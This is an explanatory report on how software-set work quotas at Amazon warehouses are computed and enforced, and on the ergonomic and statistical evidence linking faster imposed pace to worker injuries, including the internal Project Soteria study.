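# AI Systems That Set the Pace of Human Work, and Their Effects on Safety

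## How does an algorithm set the pace of someone's work?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or judge people's work, whether or not the software learns from data. Employers use it in warehouses, on delivery rounds, in call centres and in ride-hailing, and it often sets how fast people work. The software compares what a person did with a target, such as how many items they should handle in an hour or how many minutes a trip should take. The target is a quota if missing it can lead to discipline or loss of pay, whether the employer states it as a number or as a rank among co-workers.

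Much of what outsiders know about how such a system works comes from Amazon's US warehouses. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, draws on 135 interviews and some 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, plus 285 documents from the company. It argues a case against Amazon, and Amazon's published reply calls the interviews unverified anecdotes from a small fraction of its more than 800,000 US workers. But the two sides disagree less about how the system works than about whether it hurts anyone, and many of the details below come from photographs of screens or letters by Amazon's lawyers.

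This description of a shift combines workers' accounts from several sites. A picker scans a badge and learns the day's expected rate from a screen, a whiteboard or a handheld scanner. Of the four pickers who gave the committee a figure, three reported 350 items an hour and one reported 450. The picker takes an item out of a tall robotised container, scans it, turns and puts it in a bin. A timer on the screen resets to zero and starts counting again. At 350 items an hour, the next scan is due in about ten seconds. Late in the morning, a manager may send the picker their rate and rank so far. One packer was told that her rate between six and eleven o'clock was 262.54 boxes an hour, which ranked her eighth of 63. The restroom can be a long walk away, and the timer runs during the walk. At 350 items an hour, a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks comes to 3,150 items.

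### From a scan to a warning

Each time the scanner reads a barcode, the system stores who scanned what, and when. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* describes a French case against Amazon's logistics subsidiary, in which a supervisor could see the time of each scan, the number of items in the last hour, the person's working time, any interruptions and the latest error. The scanners supplied data for 43 quality indicators in all. Work that involves few scans, such as carrying bins to the picking area or training a new colleague, leaves little record.

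The software uses the timestamps to compute a rate (items per hour) and what Amazon calls takt time, the seconds between one scan and the next. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, and that stretching, restroom visits, machine faults and conversations all counted against him. Because the target is an average, a worker who pauses has to work faster the rest of the time. A worker who averages 13 seconds a scan makes 277 scans an hour, and to make that many with a five-minute stop, he has to average just under 12 seconds while working.

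The software also computes time off task, the minutes in which it records no work from a person who is on shift. The employer chooses how long a gap must last before it counts, and Amazon has changed its rule. In 2020 the company told members of Congress that it began counting once five minutes or more of unplanned time passed between scans. By 2024 it was describing two measures to the committee. "Unknown idle time" covers inactivity at a logged-in workstation, or at least thirty minutes in total logged out without a valid reason. Amazon now uses "time off task" only for workers with more than an hour of idle time in a shift.

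In Amazon's French warehouses, a scanner had to be inactive for more than ten consecutive minutes before the system logged idle time, and a separate indicator tracked the minutes on either side of a scheduled break, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. EDPB's *Employee monitoring* describes a third indicator, the "stow machine gun", which signals an error when someone shelving goods scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) summarises a December 2025 ruling in which France's highest administrative court found the measures of scanning and idle time lawful. The court accepted that the stow machine gun exists to catch misplaced stock and does not pressure people to work faster.

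The system then compares each worker's rate with a target, and workers learn the result in different ways. Some see their expected and actual rates side by side throughout the shift. Others check a kiosk, which adds a percentile ranking on Thursdays, or hear from a manager days later. Many workstations also run games in which faster work moves the player up a leaderboard. Amazon says the games are voluntary and denies that they are meant to speed people up. But one low-level manager showed the committee auditing software that required her to check that the games screen was on. The software also included a claim that games had raised productivity by 20% over time.

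Managers have a dashboard that compares each site's rates and takt times with company benchmarks. At several sites, at least, junior managers must also visit the slowest workers every shift and ask them to recite their expected rate and takt time. For one shelving job, these were 250 units an hour and 12 seconds. Managers can also use the data to decide which job a person does. The Nation (2024) describes a man whose managers kept him on shelving, one of the hardest jobs in the building, for four months because his tracked rate was good.

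Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the company compares each eligible worker every week with others doing the same work at the same site, and that the slowest five percent may face discipline. Eligible workers are entry-level employees with at least 160 hours of experience who spent at least five hours in that job that week. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon describes the rate of termination as "very low".

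Idle time is treated separately. In December 2023 the system logged 48 idle minutes for one man between 7:30 and 12:10. He explained that he had needed the restroom several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking and issued a first written warning for the other 34. The measuring was automatic, but the manager talked to him and decided how many minutes to excuse, so The Nation's description of an automatic discipline system only partly fits this case.

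### Where the target comes from

The oldest method is the engineered time standard. An analyst splits a job into motions, times each one or looks it up in a table of standard values, corrects for how hard the observed worker was trying, and adds an allowance for rest and interruptions:

standard time = observed time × effort rating × (1 + allowance)

Suppose a pick takes 10 seconds, the analyst judges the worker to be going 10% faster than normal, and the allowance is 15%. The standard is then 10 × 1.10 × 1.15 = 12.65 seconds, or about 285 picks an hour. A former packer near St. Louis gave the committee a card that looks like the result of such a study. It listed the seconds she had for each step of packing a box, 37 in total, and her target was 80 boxes an hour. Eighty boxes at 37 seconds each take 49 minutes, leaving about eleven minutes an hour for everything the card left out. One merit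 of a standard like this is that someone can dispute it line by line, but timing the steps does not show whether a worker's body can keep up the pace for years.

A target can also be based on co-workers' output. Amazon writes that it bases its expectations on what a site's team is accomplishing that week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so that it asks only for what the vast majority are already doing. This is why it says, in KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, that it has no "fixed quotas". The targets may not be fixed, but a worker who can lose a job for ranking too low has a quota in practice, and California's labor commissioner took that view when she fined the company.

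Forecasts supply the third kind of target. Here the pace drops out of a division:

required rate = expected volume ÷ (people × hours)

If a warehouse must ship 12,000 items in five hours and has eight pickers, each must pick 300 an hour. If two call in sick, the other six must each pick 400 an hour, though no one has re-timed the job or judged that people can do it faster. In manufacturing, the pace needed to meet customer demand was the original meaning of "takt time". AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes software that plans labour for more than a hundred sorting centres and over 100,000 workers a year, working out week by week how many people each centre needs and when. If the forecast is too low, the people on shift have to work faster. Delivery apps similarly predict the minutes for each leg and stop and fit as many as they can into a shift, so a courier has to make up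 the time lost to anything the prediction omitted, such as a slow lift or a full car park.

### A target that rises by itself

Rank-based targets have an odd property, which a small invented example brings out. Ten pickers work at 200, 210, 220 and so on up to 290 items an hour. Their average is 245. The employer dismisses the slowest and hires a replacement who works at the average of the remaining nine, which is 250. The average of the ten is now 250 and the slowest rate is 210, though nobody issued a new target. Repeating the step gives:

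| Dismissals so far | Average rate | Slowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245.0 | 200 |
| 1 | 250.0 | 210 |
| 2 | 254.4 | 220 |
| 3 | 258.3 | 230 |
| 4 | 261.4 | 240 |

The picker who does 240 an hour began as the fifth slowest and is now the slowest, without having slowed down. Each round raises the average by one ninth of the gap between it and the slowest worker's rate, so the average rises more slowly as the workers' rates get closer together.

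The pace can rise even if nobody is dismissed, because someone is always the slowest. If the picker at 200 items an hour gets scared and speeds up to 215, the picker at 210 becomes the slowest and has the same reason to hurry.

How much the average rises in practice depends on details the example leaves out. If the replacement is a beginner who also does 200, the average returns to 245. A floor can also stop the rise. In 2020 Amazon's system flagged people in the bottom five percent only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less. With an expected rate of 245, it would have flagged none of the ten pickers. The committee did not know whether the half-rate condition still applied. If the expected rate is the team's average, the floor also rises, at half the speed. The example shows that such a target can rise without anyone deciding to raise it, but it is not evidence that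 rates have risen at any particular warehouse.

### From the stopwatch to the scanner

Employers timed work long before they had computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, began timing the separate motions of steelworkers in Philadelphia in the early 1880s, and his *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) made the practice famous. Workers disliked it from the start. Moulders at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal walked out over a stopwatch study in 1911, and from 1915 until 1949 Congress used conditions on military budgets to bar the method. Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which started near Detroit in 1913, made much of this timing unnecessary because it brought the car to the worker and took it away again. By the late 1940s engineers were selling tables of standard times for reaching, grasping and turning, so an office could set a target for a job before anyone had done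 it.

In a time study, an observer watched a few people for a few hours and set a standard that applied to everyone in the job until the next visit. A scanner records every item, so the employer can hold each person to account separately, even by the hour. The employer can also change the standard. According to the Senate HELP Committee, expected rates at Amazon differ between buildings and change even for the same job in the same building.

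Machine pacing means that equipment or software, rather than the worker, fixes the timing of the work, as both Ford's line and Amazon's scanner do. A conveyor sets one speed for everyone along it, and a worker who falls behind knows at once, because the next item has already arrived. At one Amazon site, a new belt was put into use for the company's Prime Day sale without the feature that should have stopped it when it jammed, and workers had to clear packages while more kept coming, according to a witness in the Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024). A picker with a scanner can always stop without items piling up, but the lost seconds count towards an average, and the consequence may come a week later. Pickers therefore have some room to hurry now and rest later, which a belt does not allow. Their pace is also harder for an outsider to see. An inspector can time a belt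 by standing beside it, but a software pace is stored in a database and may differ for two people at neighbouring stations.

People who choose their own pace may work just as fast as people whose pace is set for them, but they can slow down when a wrist starts to ache, or lift a heavy box carefully, without having to make up the time.

### Rules, and software that learns

Little of the machinery in the disciplinary part of these systems would count as artificial intelligence. Dividing items by hours is arithmetic, and so is sorting a list and marking the bottom five percent. The French thresholds of 1.25 seconds and ten minutes are fixed rules. A rank-based target moves every week, but it moves because the people do, and a spreadsheet could produce it. (One that a worker gave the committee, apparently in use at more than sixty sites, did much of this work.)

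Machine learning is used at an earlier stage, in forecasting and in assigning people to tasks. BloombergQuint's *Inside Amazon Flagship Fulfillment Center Where Machines Run the Show* reports that in the spring of 2019 Amazon told managers at its BFI4 warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, software that issued new staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it but were told to mostly leave it alone so it could learn from its mistakes. At first it overreacted to small shifts in demand, sending people to new stations and ordering them back a couple of hours later, but it improved. A former head of the shipping department recalled that his team had initially outperformed it. For couriers, travel time estimates commonly come from models trained on past trips, so the model's output directly sets the deadline. In a warehouse, the model affects pace less directly, by setting how many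 people handle a given volume of work. Simple rules are then used to assess how well each person keeps up.

### Counting the injuries

Most of the evidence on whether an imposed pace hurts people uses one statistic, the injury rate:

injury rate = recorded cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. A warehouse with 120 cases in 2.4 million hours has a rate of 10. Dividing by hours keeps a site from looking dangerous merely because it is large or its employees work a lot of overtime.

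The formula can mislead over short periods. An internal Amazon graph put total injuries in the week of Prime Day 2019 at just under 45 per 100 workers. The graph plots weekly figures on the same scale as the industry's yearly average, so about one worker in a hundred got hurt that week. That is a very high rate, but the Senate HELP Committee wrongly describes the figure as nearly half the warehouse workforce.

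The official figure includes only recordable cases. Under federal rules, an employer must record a work injury that leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. The last criterion is important because it depends on the treatment the worker receives, which the employer often influences. For example, two workers might strain the same shoulder muscle. One sees a doctor who prescribes physiotherapy, so the injury must be recorded. The other gets an ice pack from the company's first-aid room and goes back to work, and that injury may never be recorded.

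In the 2019 graph, the recordable rate for that same week was a little over 10, less than a quarter of the total. Many of the other injuries were presumably bruises and small cuts, which the rules are meant to exclude. The committee argues that some were more serious, and accuses Amazon of keeping people with serious injuries in its first-aid rooms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, wrote to one Missouri warehouse in January 2024 that nobody can receive "first" aid for the same acute injury on a tenth or thirtieth visit. The committee also counted recordkeeping violations at at least 20 Amazon sites since July 2019. Amazon answers that its staff may see an outside doctor whenever they wish and that an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors. The citations establish that some injuries went unrecorded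 or were misfiled, but not how many.

Undercounting of injuries extends well beyond one company. Workers who fear a warning may not report an injury, and those who expect to leave within months may not connect a sore back with the job until after they have left. This matters especially for musculoskeletal disorders (injuries of muscles, tendons, nerves or joints), which build up slowly. Recording habits also differ between employers and change over time, so a firm that starts sending people to doctors more readily will look more dangerous even if it has not become so. Counting only injuries that lead to days off work helps somewhat, since absences are hard to overlook, but an employer can lower that number by offering light duty instead of leave. If the pressure to work faster also discourages reporting, recorded injuries will understate the effect of pace when fast and slow workplaces are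 compared.

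## Why would a faster pace injure people?

Most of the injuries that researchers link to pace develop over weeks or years in tendons, nerves and spinal discs. These tissues can bear heavy loads if they have time to recover between them. *Hand Activity* (2018), the documentation for a limit set by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), describes what happens in the wrist. Each grip stresses the finger tendons and the median nerve, which run through the same narrow channel, and over time the connective tissue around them thickens. If this puts pressure on the nerve, the person gets carpal tunnel syndrome, with numbness, tingling and a weak grip. Lifting squeezes the discs of the lower back, and many repetitions can damage tissue that one lift would leave unharmed. The injuries come from overload combined with too little recovery, not from load alone, since some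 tissues get stronger with use.

The effect of a force on the hand depends on how much of the hand's strength it requires, and that share changes with posture. A woman of average strength who hooks her fingers under a book weighing 25 newtons (about 2.5 kg) uses about 8% of her grip strength. ACGIH calculates that pinching the same book from the sides takes 54% of her pinch strength if her skin is moist. With dry skin, she cannot hold it this way.

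A faster pace injures people mainly by making them repeat motions more often with less time to recover, and recovery time shrinks faster than the pace grows. *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), done for the US Department of Agriculture, measured workers who hang live chickens on moving shackles. Each hand exertion lasts about 1.6 seconds. At 14.6 exertions a minute, the hand would rest for 2.5 seconds between exertions, but at twice that pace it rests for only 0.45 seconds.

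### The hand-activity limit

ACGIH's limit combines how busy the hand is with how hard it works. It applies to people who repeat similar hand movements for four to eight hours a day. The measure of busyness is the hand activity level, which runs from 0 (hands idle most of the time) to 10 (rapid movement that the worker struggles to keep up). A trained observer can rate it by eye, or an analyst can compute it from video:

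hand activity level = 6.56 × ln(D) × F^1.31 ÷ (1 + 3.18 × F^1.31)

F is the number of hand exertions per second. D is the duty cycle, the percentage of time the hand exerts more than 10% of its strength. In *A frequency–duty cycle equation for the ACGIH hand activity level*, Radwin, Azari and colleagues (2015) found the equation by fitting curves to experts' ratings of 33 jobs. They warn against relying on it for work faster than 1.5 exertions a second, because only two of the jobs exceeded that rate.

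Peak force is the level that the hand exceeds only 10% of the time. The analyst divides it by the hand's maximum strength in the same posture and multiplies by 10 to get a score. Workers or observers can estimate this score on a scale, but Harris-Adamson and colleagues put electrodes on the forearms of 277 poultry workers and compared the muscles' electrical activity on the job with their activity at full effort. The score depends on the worker's strength. If a job scores 4 for a woman with a grip of 300 newtons, it scores 6.6 for a woman with a grip of 183 newtons, who is weaker than 95% of women.

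The score then takes two steps:

force limit = 0.56 × (10 − hand activity level)

hand-activity score = peak force ÷ force limit

A score above 1.0 counts as high risk. ACGIH also sets a lower "action limit", two points of force below the main one, at which employers should start training people and watching for early symptoms. Even the main limit is already a compromise between health and output. ACGIH expects some workers to develop symptoms at that limit, and says it could not protect everyone "without profoundly affecting work rates".

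### One job at different paces

For live hanging, the poultry study's model starts from 29.2 exertions a minute (0.487 a second), a duty cycle of 78.1% and a peak force of 3.94. Putting these into the equations gives:

hand activity level = 6.56 × 4.358 × 0.389 ÷ 2.238 = 4.97

force limit = 0.56 × (10 − 4.97) = 2.82

hand-activity score = 3.94 ÷ 2.82 = 1.40

Now halve the pace, keeping the force and the length of each exertion the same. The duty cycle also halves, to 39%. The activity level falls to 2.52, the force limit rises to 4.19, and the score comes to 0.94. Other paces fall into line as follows:

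| Exertions a minute | Duty cycle | Hand activity level | Force limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | 39% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.94 |
| 16.9 | 45% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 53% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 67% | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 29.2 | 78% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.40 |
| 35 | 94% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.64 |

The score crosses 1.0 at about 17 exertions a minute. This threshold is approximate because ACGIH advises rounding the activity level to a whole number, and every pace from about 15 to 20 would then score roughly 1.0.

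People may use more force when they work faster. ACGIH gives the example of a packer who puts six boxes in a carton. At an easy pace, a carton takes 22 seconds, the activity level is 4 and the peak force is 3, for a score of 0.89. On incentive pay, the packer drops the pauses, a carton takes 13 seconds and the activity level rises to 6. ACGIH also raises the peak force to 4, because the packer has to move the boxes more sharply. The score doubles to 1.79, and about half of the increase comes from the extra force. (In ACGIH's text, the slower job is below the action limit, but under its current equations the job is above it.) Harris-Adamson and colleagues also lower the force in their model as the hand gets more rest. Their score for live hanging at 18 exertions a minute is 0.7, but it would be 1.03 if force were constant.

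### What happened to workers above the limit

Yung, Dale and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the Effect of the 2018 Revised ACGIH® Hand Activity Threshold Limit*, tested the limit on a pooled cohort of 4,321 workers, recording how long each went before a first case of carpal tunnel syndrome. Workers with a score above 1.0 had twice the risk of the least exposed group. The poultry study also prints more detailed results from an international cohort. The hazard ratio compares the rate of new cases with the rate at the lowest exposure:

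| Hand-activity score | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9–2.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1–4.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.6–5.1 |
| 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.8–5.7 |

A worker exactly at the limit therefore already has about double the risk. *Effectiveness of new guidelines to prevent workplace hand wrist MSDs*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that keeping everyone under the current limit would have prevented 47 carpal tunnel cases, only a quarter of those in the cohort. The looser 2001 limit would have prevented 21.

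Other disorders show a similar pattern. Werner and colleagues, whom Radwin and colleagues cite, followed 501 industrial and clerical workers for 5.4 years and found that exceeding ACGIH's limit was associated with increased pain (odds ratio 2.14). *Quantitative Measures of Physical Risk Factors Associated with Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders* lists an odds ratio of 2.46 for tennis elbow among women who do repetitive tasks for at least four hours a day.

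These people were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Burt and colleagues adjusted for obesity and job strain, and the limit still predicted carpal tunnel syndrome. A bigger doubt for warehouse work is how much repetition matters when the items are light. *Biomechanical risk factors for carpal tunnel syndrome*, by Harris-Adamson, Eisen and colleagues, pooled data on 2,474 US workers from five research groups. According to ACGIH, risk in that cohort rose once people spent more than 11% of their time in forceful exertions, meaning a pinch above 9 newtons or a grip above 45 newtons. ACGIH later changed the slope of its limit to reflect the importance of force. The evidence is strongest for work that is both fast and forceful, and weaker for light, repetitive work such as scanning paperbacks all day.

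### Backs and lifting

The limit covers only the hand, wrist and forearm. It leaves out injuries to the shoulders, neck, back and legs, as well as cuts and falls. Cold, vibration and awkward postures held for a long time can make a job riskier than its score indicates, and ACGIH leaves adjusting for them to professional judgement.

For the lower back, ergonomists use a lifting equation from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency. *The effect of clinically elevated body mass index on physiological stress* gives it as:

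recommended weight = 51 pounds × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

The recommended maximum is 51 pounds under ideal conditions, and each multiplier can only lower it. HM and VM account for where the load is, DM for how far it travels vertically, AM for twisting and CM for the quality of the grip. FM accounts for pace, based on how often the person lifts and for how long. The lifting index is the actual weight divided by the recommended weight, and above 1.0 some workers are at risk of back injury.

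In NIOSH's standard table, the frequency multiplier (FM) for a full shift is 0.65 at two lifts a minute, 0.45 at four and 0.27 at six. If everything else is ideal, a 20-pound box has a lifting index of 0.60 at two lifts a minute, 0.87 at four and 1.45 at six. For someone who lifts for an hour or less, FM at six lifts a minute is 0.75, and the same box is well within the limit.

### Hurrying, heat and fatigue

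A faster pace can also cause sudden injuries. A person in a hurry has less time to check the floor, keep a knife clear of the other hand or wait for a forklift to pass. Safety steps take time. A picker with a target of 350 items an hour could pick about three items in the half minute spent fetching a stepladder, and a colleague who stops to help with a heavy box loses time too. This gives us reason to expect that people skip such steps, but it doesn't show how often.

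Faster work also warms the body, because muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into movement and release the rest as heat. On a hot day, people who have to meet a fixed target may keep going until they feel faint, which is especially dangerous beside machinery or on a ladder.

Tired muscles make both gradual and sudden injuries more likely. Harris-Adamson and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which people gripped harder when they had to work fast, then lost strength as they tired. Rest breaks made the task feel easier. But very short pauses may not help much. Januario and colleagues found that at a quick pace, a pause every two minutes changed neither muscle activity nor how hard the work felt. Long shifts add to the risk. A review by Wagstaff and Sigstad Lie found that people working 12 hours a day had twice the accident risk of those working eight.

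ACGIH has a separate limit for arm fatigue, which caps average force as a share of maximum strength:

highest average force = 0.066 − 0.143 × ln(duty cycle)

Here the duty cycle is a fraction. The cap is 10% of maximum strength at a duty cycle of 78%, and 17% at a duty cycle of 48%. The chicken hangers averaged 24% of maximum strength at the faster pace. In the poultry study's model, they would have to slow to about 18 exertions a minute to get down to the fatigue limit.

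### Why the relation need not be a straight line

In the live-hanging example, each extra exertion a minute adds about 0.03 to the score between 15 and 20 exertions a minute, and about 0.04 between 29 and 35. The force limit falls as the hand gets busier, so the same force produces a higher score. If each exertion takes 1.6 seconds, the hand has no rest left at 37 a minute. To go faster than that, a worker must make each movement quicker, which may take more force. A target can also have little effect while workers still have idle time to cut, and a much larger effect once they have to cut the time they spend on safety.

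Slow repetitive work may still be harmful. ACGIH cites Italian data in which the risk of carpal tunnel syndrome rose in a straight line from a hand activity level of 2 upwards. The confidence intervals in the international cohort are too wide to show whether the relation is a line or a curve.

### Offsetting a faster pace

An employer can lower the strain on each worker without reducing total output. One way is to redesign the job so it takes less force, for example with sharper knives, better handles or a bench at the right height. Cutting peak force by 29% would bring the chicken hangers' score down to 1.0 at the original pace of 29.2 exertions a minute. Without that change, they would have to slow down by 42% to reach the same score.

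Rotation helps if the second task rests the same muscles and tendons. Suppose a worker spends half the shift hanging birds, with an activity level of 5 and a force of 3.94, and the other half on a light task with an activity level of 2 and a force of 2. ACGIH allows three ways of averaging the two tasks. Averaging the activity levels and keeping the higher force gives a score of 1.08. Averaging the two tasks' scores gives 0.93, and averaging force and activity separately gives 0.82. The rotation fails under the first method and passes under the other two.

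Adding people works through the piece rate, the number of items one worker handles per minute. When workers share a line evenly:

piece rate = line speed ÷ staffing level

In the poultry study's model, an average of 6.8 people hang birds on a line that moves at 163.4 birds a minute, so each person hangs about 24 a minute. With force held constant, lowering their score to 1.0 would require slowing the line to about 95 birds a minute or raising staffing to about 12 people. Absences undo part of the gain from extra staff, as they do in a warehouse. If two of the 12 hangers are missing and the line keeps its speed, the score for the other ten rises from 0.99 to 1.08. In pig plants, *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) found that each extra piece a minute raised the odds of a score above 1.0 by 7%.

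## Do algorithmic quotas raise injury rates in warehouses?

Amazon's US warehouses record injuries at a much higher rate than other companies' warehouses, and many workers blame the quotas. Injury records alone aren't enough to tell whether they are right, because Amazon also differs from its competitors in its robots, shifts and how it handles injured workers. The most direct evidence is an internal study of what happened after Amazon stopped disciplining people for slow work in 2020.

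### Choosing a comparison group

In *Failure to Deliver* (2025), the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US labour unions, analysed the yearly injury summaries that employers must send to OSHA for each warehouse with 20 or more employees. In 2024 Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.7 at all other companies' warehouses. Amazon reports that its US warehousing rate fell a further 16% in 2025, which would bring it to about 5.2. Some of that fall may have causes outside the company, since cases fell across private industry for the third year running, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*.

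Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with that of warehouses that have 1,000 or more employees. This choice made a large difference to the comparison in 2023, when Amazon's rate was 6.5.

| Comparison group, 2023 | Injuries per 100 workers | Amazon's rate is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| All warehouses, including Amazon's | 4.8 | 35% |
| Warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, including Amazon's | 5.4 | 20% |
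| All warehouses except Amazon's | 3.7 | 76% |
| Warehouses with over 1,000 employees, except Amazon's | 3.8 | 71% |

The first two averages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, through the Senate HELP Committee. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated the third. The fourth comes from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a worker advocacy group, through The Nation.

Without Amazon, large warehouses have almost the same injury rate as warehouses of all sizes. The official average for large warehouses is high mainly because Amazon employs nearly 80% of their workers. Suppose a company employs 80% of the workers in a group and has an injury rate of 6, while everyone else has a rate of 3. The group's average is 5.4, so the company's rate is only 11% above average even though it is double that of its competitors. The all-warehouse average has the same problem to a smaller degree,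 because Amazon has 37% of all US warehouse jobs, according to NELP's *Amazon's Outsized Role*.

Amazon defends its choice by saying that the buildings in this comparison average 1,400 employees. The committee replies that only 168 of 419 buildings had more than 1,000 employees in 2023. Both figures can be correct, because a few buildings with several thousand employees raise the average. The disagreement is fairly unimportant given the last row of the table.

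Amazon's objection about industry codes is harder to dismiss. It told The Nation that its competitors report their injuries under different codes, which would distort any industry average. The choice of code can also change how a site compares with its industry. In its reports for 2021, Amazon moved 393 sites from general warehousing to courier services, though the Strategic Organizing Center found no discernible change in the work. Amazon's courier sites had an injury rate of 6.3 in 2023, nearly the same as its warehouses. But because the courier industry's average was 9.7, the courier sites were below their industry's average even though the warehouses were above theirs.

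The gap between Amazon and other warehouses also varies by place. NELP's *Fighting for Safe Work* gives New York State injury rates of 8.2 for Amazon and 6.9 for other warehousing and logistics sites, a difference of only 19%. Injury rates vary far more among Amazon's own warehouses. One in Spokane, Washington, had 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, while almost a third of the company's warehouses were at or below the industry average. Amazon ranks workers against their colleagues throughout its network, so the existence of a quota alone cannot explain this variation. Differences in the rates workers must meet, the goods they lift or the layout of the building might explain it.

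### An excess of light duty

OSHA's files divide recorded injuries by what happened to the worker afterwards. These are the rates for 2024 per 100 full-time workers, rounded:

| Outcome | Amazon's warehouses | Other warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Days off work | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Light duty (restricted work or a transfer) | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Other recorded cases | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The Strategic Organizing Center counts injuries as serious if they led to days off or light duty. By that measure, Amazon's serious injury rate is almost double that of its competitors. Amazon's rate of injuries that led to days off is lower than theirs, so the entire excess comes from injuries that led to light duty.

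Amazon emphasises its lost-time rate, which it says fell 79% in US warehousing between 2019 and 2025. Its OSHA filings show that, across its US warehouses and delivery sites, cases with days off fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 2020 and 2024, while light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Part of the improvement may come from giving hurt workers easier jobs instead of leave. Light duty can be better for the worker, but the injuries are not necessarily trivial, since the average light-duty case at Amazon in 2024 lasted 58 days.

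A company that readily offers light duty records injuries that another employer might leave out, so part of Amazon's higher recorded injury rate may reflect better recording. The alleged misuse of its first-aid rooms would lower the recorded rate. Nobody has measured the two effects together, so it is unclear whether the true gap between Amazon and other employers is smaller or larger than the recorded one.

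### Faster deliveries and fewer injuries

Amazon rejects the committee's central argument. It says that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster, but its recordable incident rate in the US fell 28% between 2019 and 2023. Delivery speed, however, is a poor measure of how fast people work. Amazon says it sped up deliveries by storing products closer to customers and removing steps along the way. A parcel can arrive a day sooner without anyone picking faster, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of pace.

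The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. These are the rates for Amazon's US warehouses:

| Year | Injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| 2017 | about 7.3 |
| 2019 | 9.0 |
| 2020 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 7.6 |
| 2022 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | about 5.2 |

Amazon measures its progress from 2019, the worst year in the series. From 2017 to 2025, its injury rate fell by about 29%, which is still substantial. In 2021 the company announced that it would halve the rate by 2025, which would have meant a rate of 3.3 if measured from 2020.

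Injury counts also rise around big sales. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, about a third more than the 770 recorded the week before. The year's highest count, 1,043, was in the week of Cyber Monday. More people work longer hours in such weeks, which would raise the counts even if the risk per hour stayed the same. The internal graph for 2019 shows a rate of just over 10 recordable injuries in Prime Day week, compared with 9.0 for the whole year in OSHA's files. The two sources may not cover exactly the same buildings, but the rise in recordable risk looks modest compared with the rise in the 2024 counts. Amazon called the committee's interim data outdated.

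Injury data from peak weeks also can't isolate the effect of the quota, because package volume, overtime and staffing change at the same time. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that a delivery station designed for around 60,000 packages a day received 120,000. Amazon adds compulsory overtime, and in the weeks before Prime Day 2021 it met only 71% of its hiring target. If someone strains a shoulder on a second consecutive twelve-hour shift while a colleague is missing, it is hard to tell how much the pace contributed.

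### Project Soteria

The most valuable evidence in the committee's December 2024 report is the internal studies it brought to light, because Amazon's own analysts wrote them for Amazon's managers. The majority staff's other evidence is slanted. Nearly 500 workers came forward with their experiences, and people with a grievance are more likely to do that. Nearly half of the documents Amazon supplied were training materials for first-aid staff, and the company handed over no emails.

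Because of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020 and stopped issuing warnings for slow work about two weeks later. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off from March until 1 May. Injuries, including those that needed only first aid, fell 40% below their 2019 level. To learn why, Project Soteria, a group drawn from several Amazon teams, analysed more than 4 million data points on the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including the weight people lifted, the number of items they handled and their disciplinary record.

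The team found that injuries correlated most strongly with the volume of orders at a site, the number of products a person handled per hour and the total weight the person lifted. Earlier injuries also predicted new ones. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work and more than doubled after a second. The team attributed this to stress and the fear of dismissal. It concluded that the pause in discipline had helped reduce injuries.

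Time off also appeared to protect people. The team estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%, and predicted that cutting the unpaid allowance from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reports by 25%. These figures don't quite match, because at the first rate, losing 14 hours would raise the risk by about 16%. The effect may be stronger when people have little time off, or the figures may come from different models.

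Soteria's team recommended extending the pause in discipline while it studied the matter further, and testing more generous time off at some sites. Senior managers rejected both ideas. The team's August 2020 report says the managers wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. In October 2020 Amazon resumed disciplining the slowest 3% of workers, a milder rule than before, but it has since returned the threshold to 5%.

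### How far Soteria's findings go

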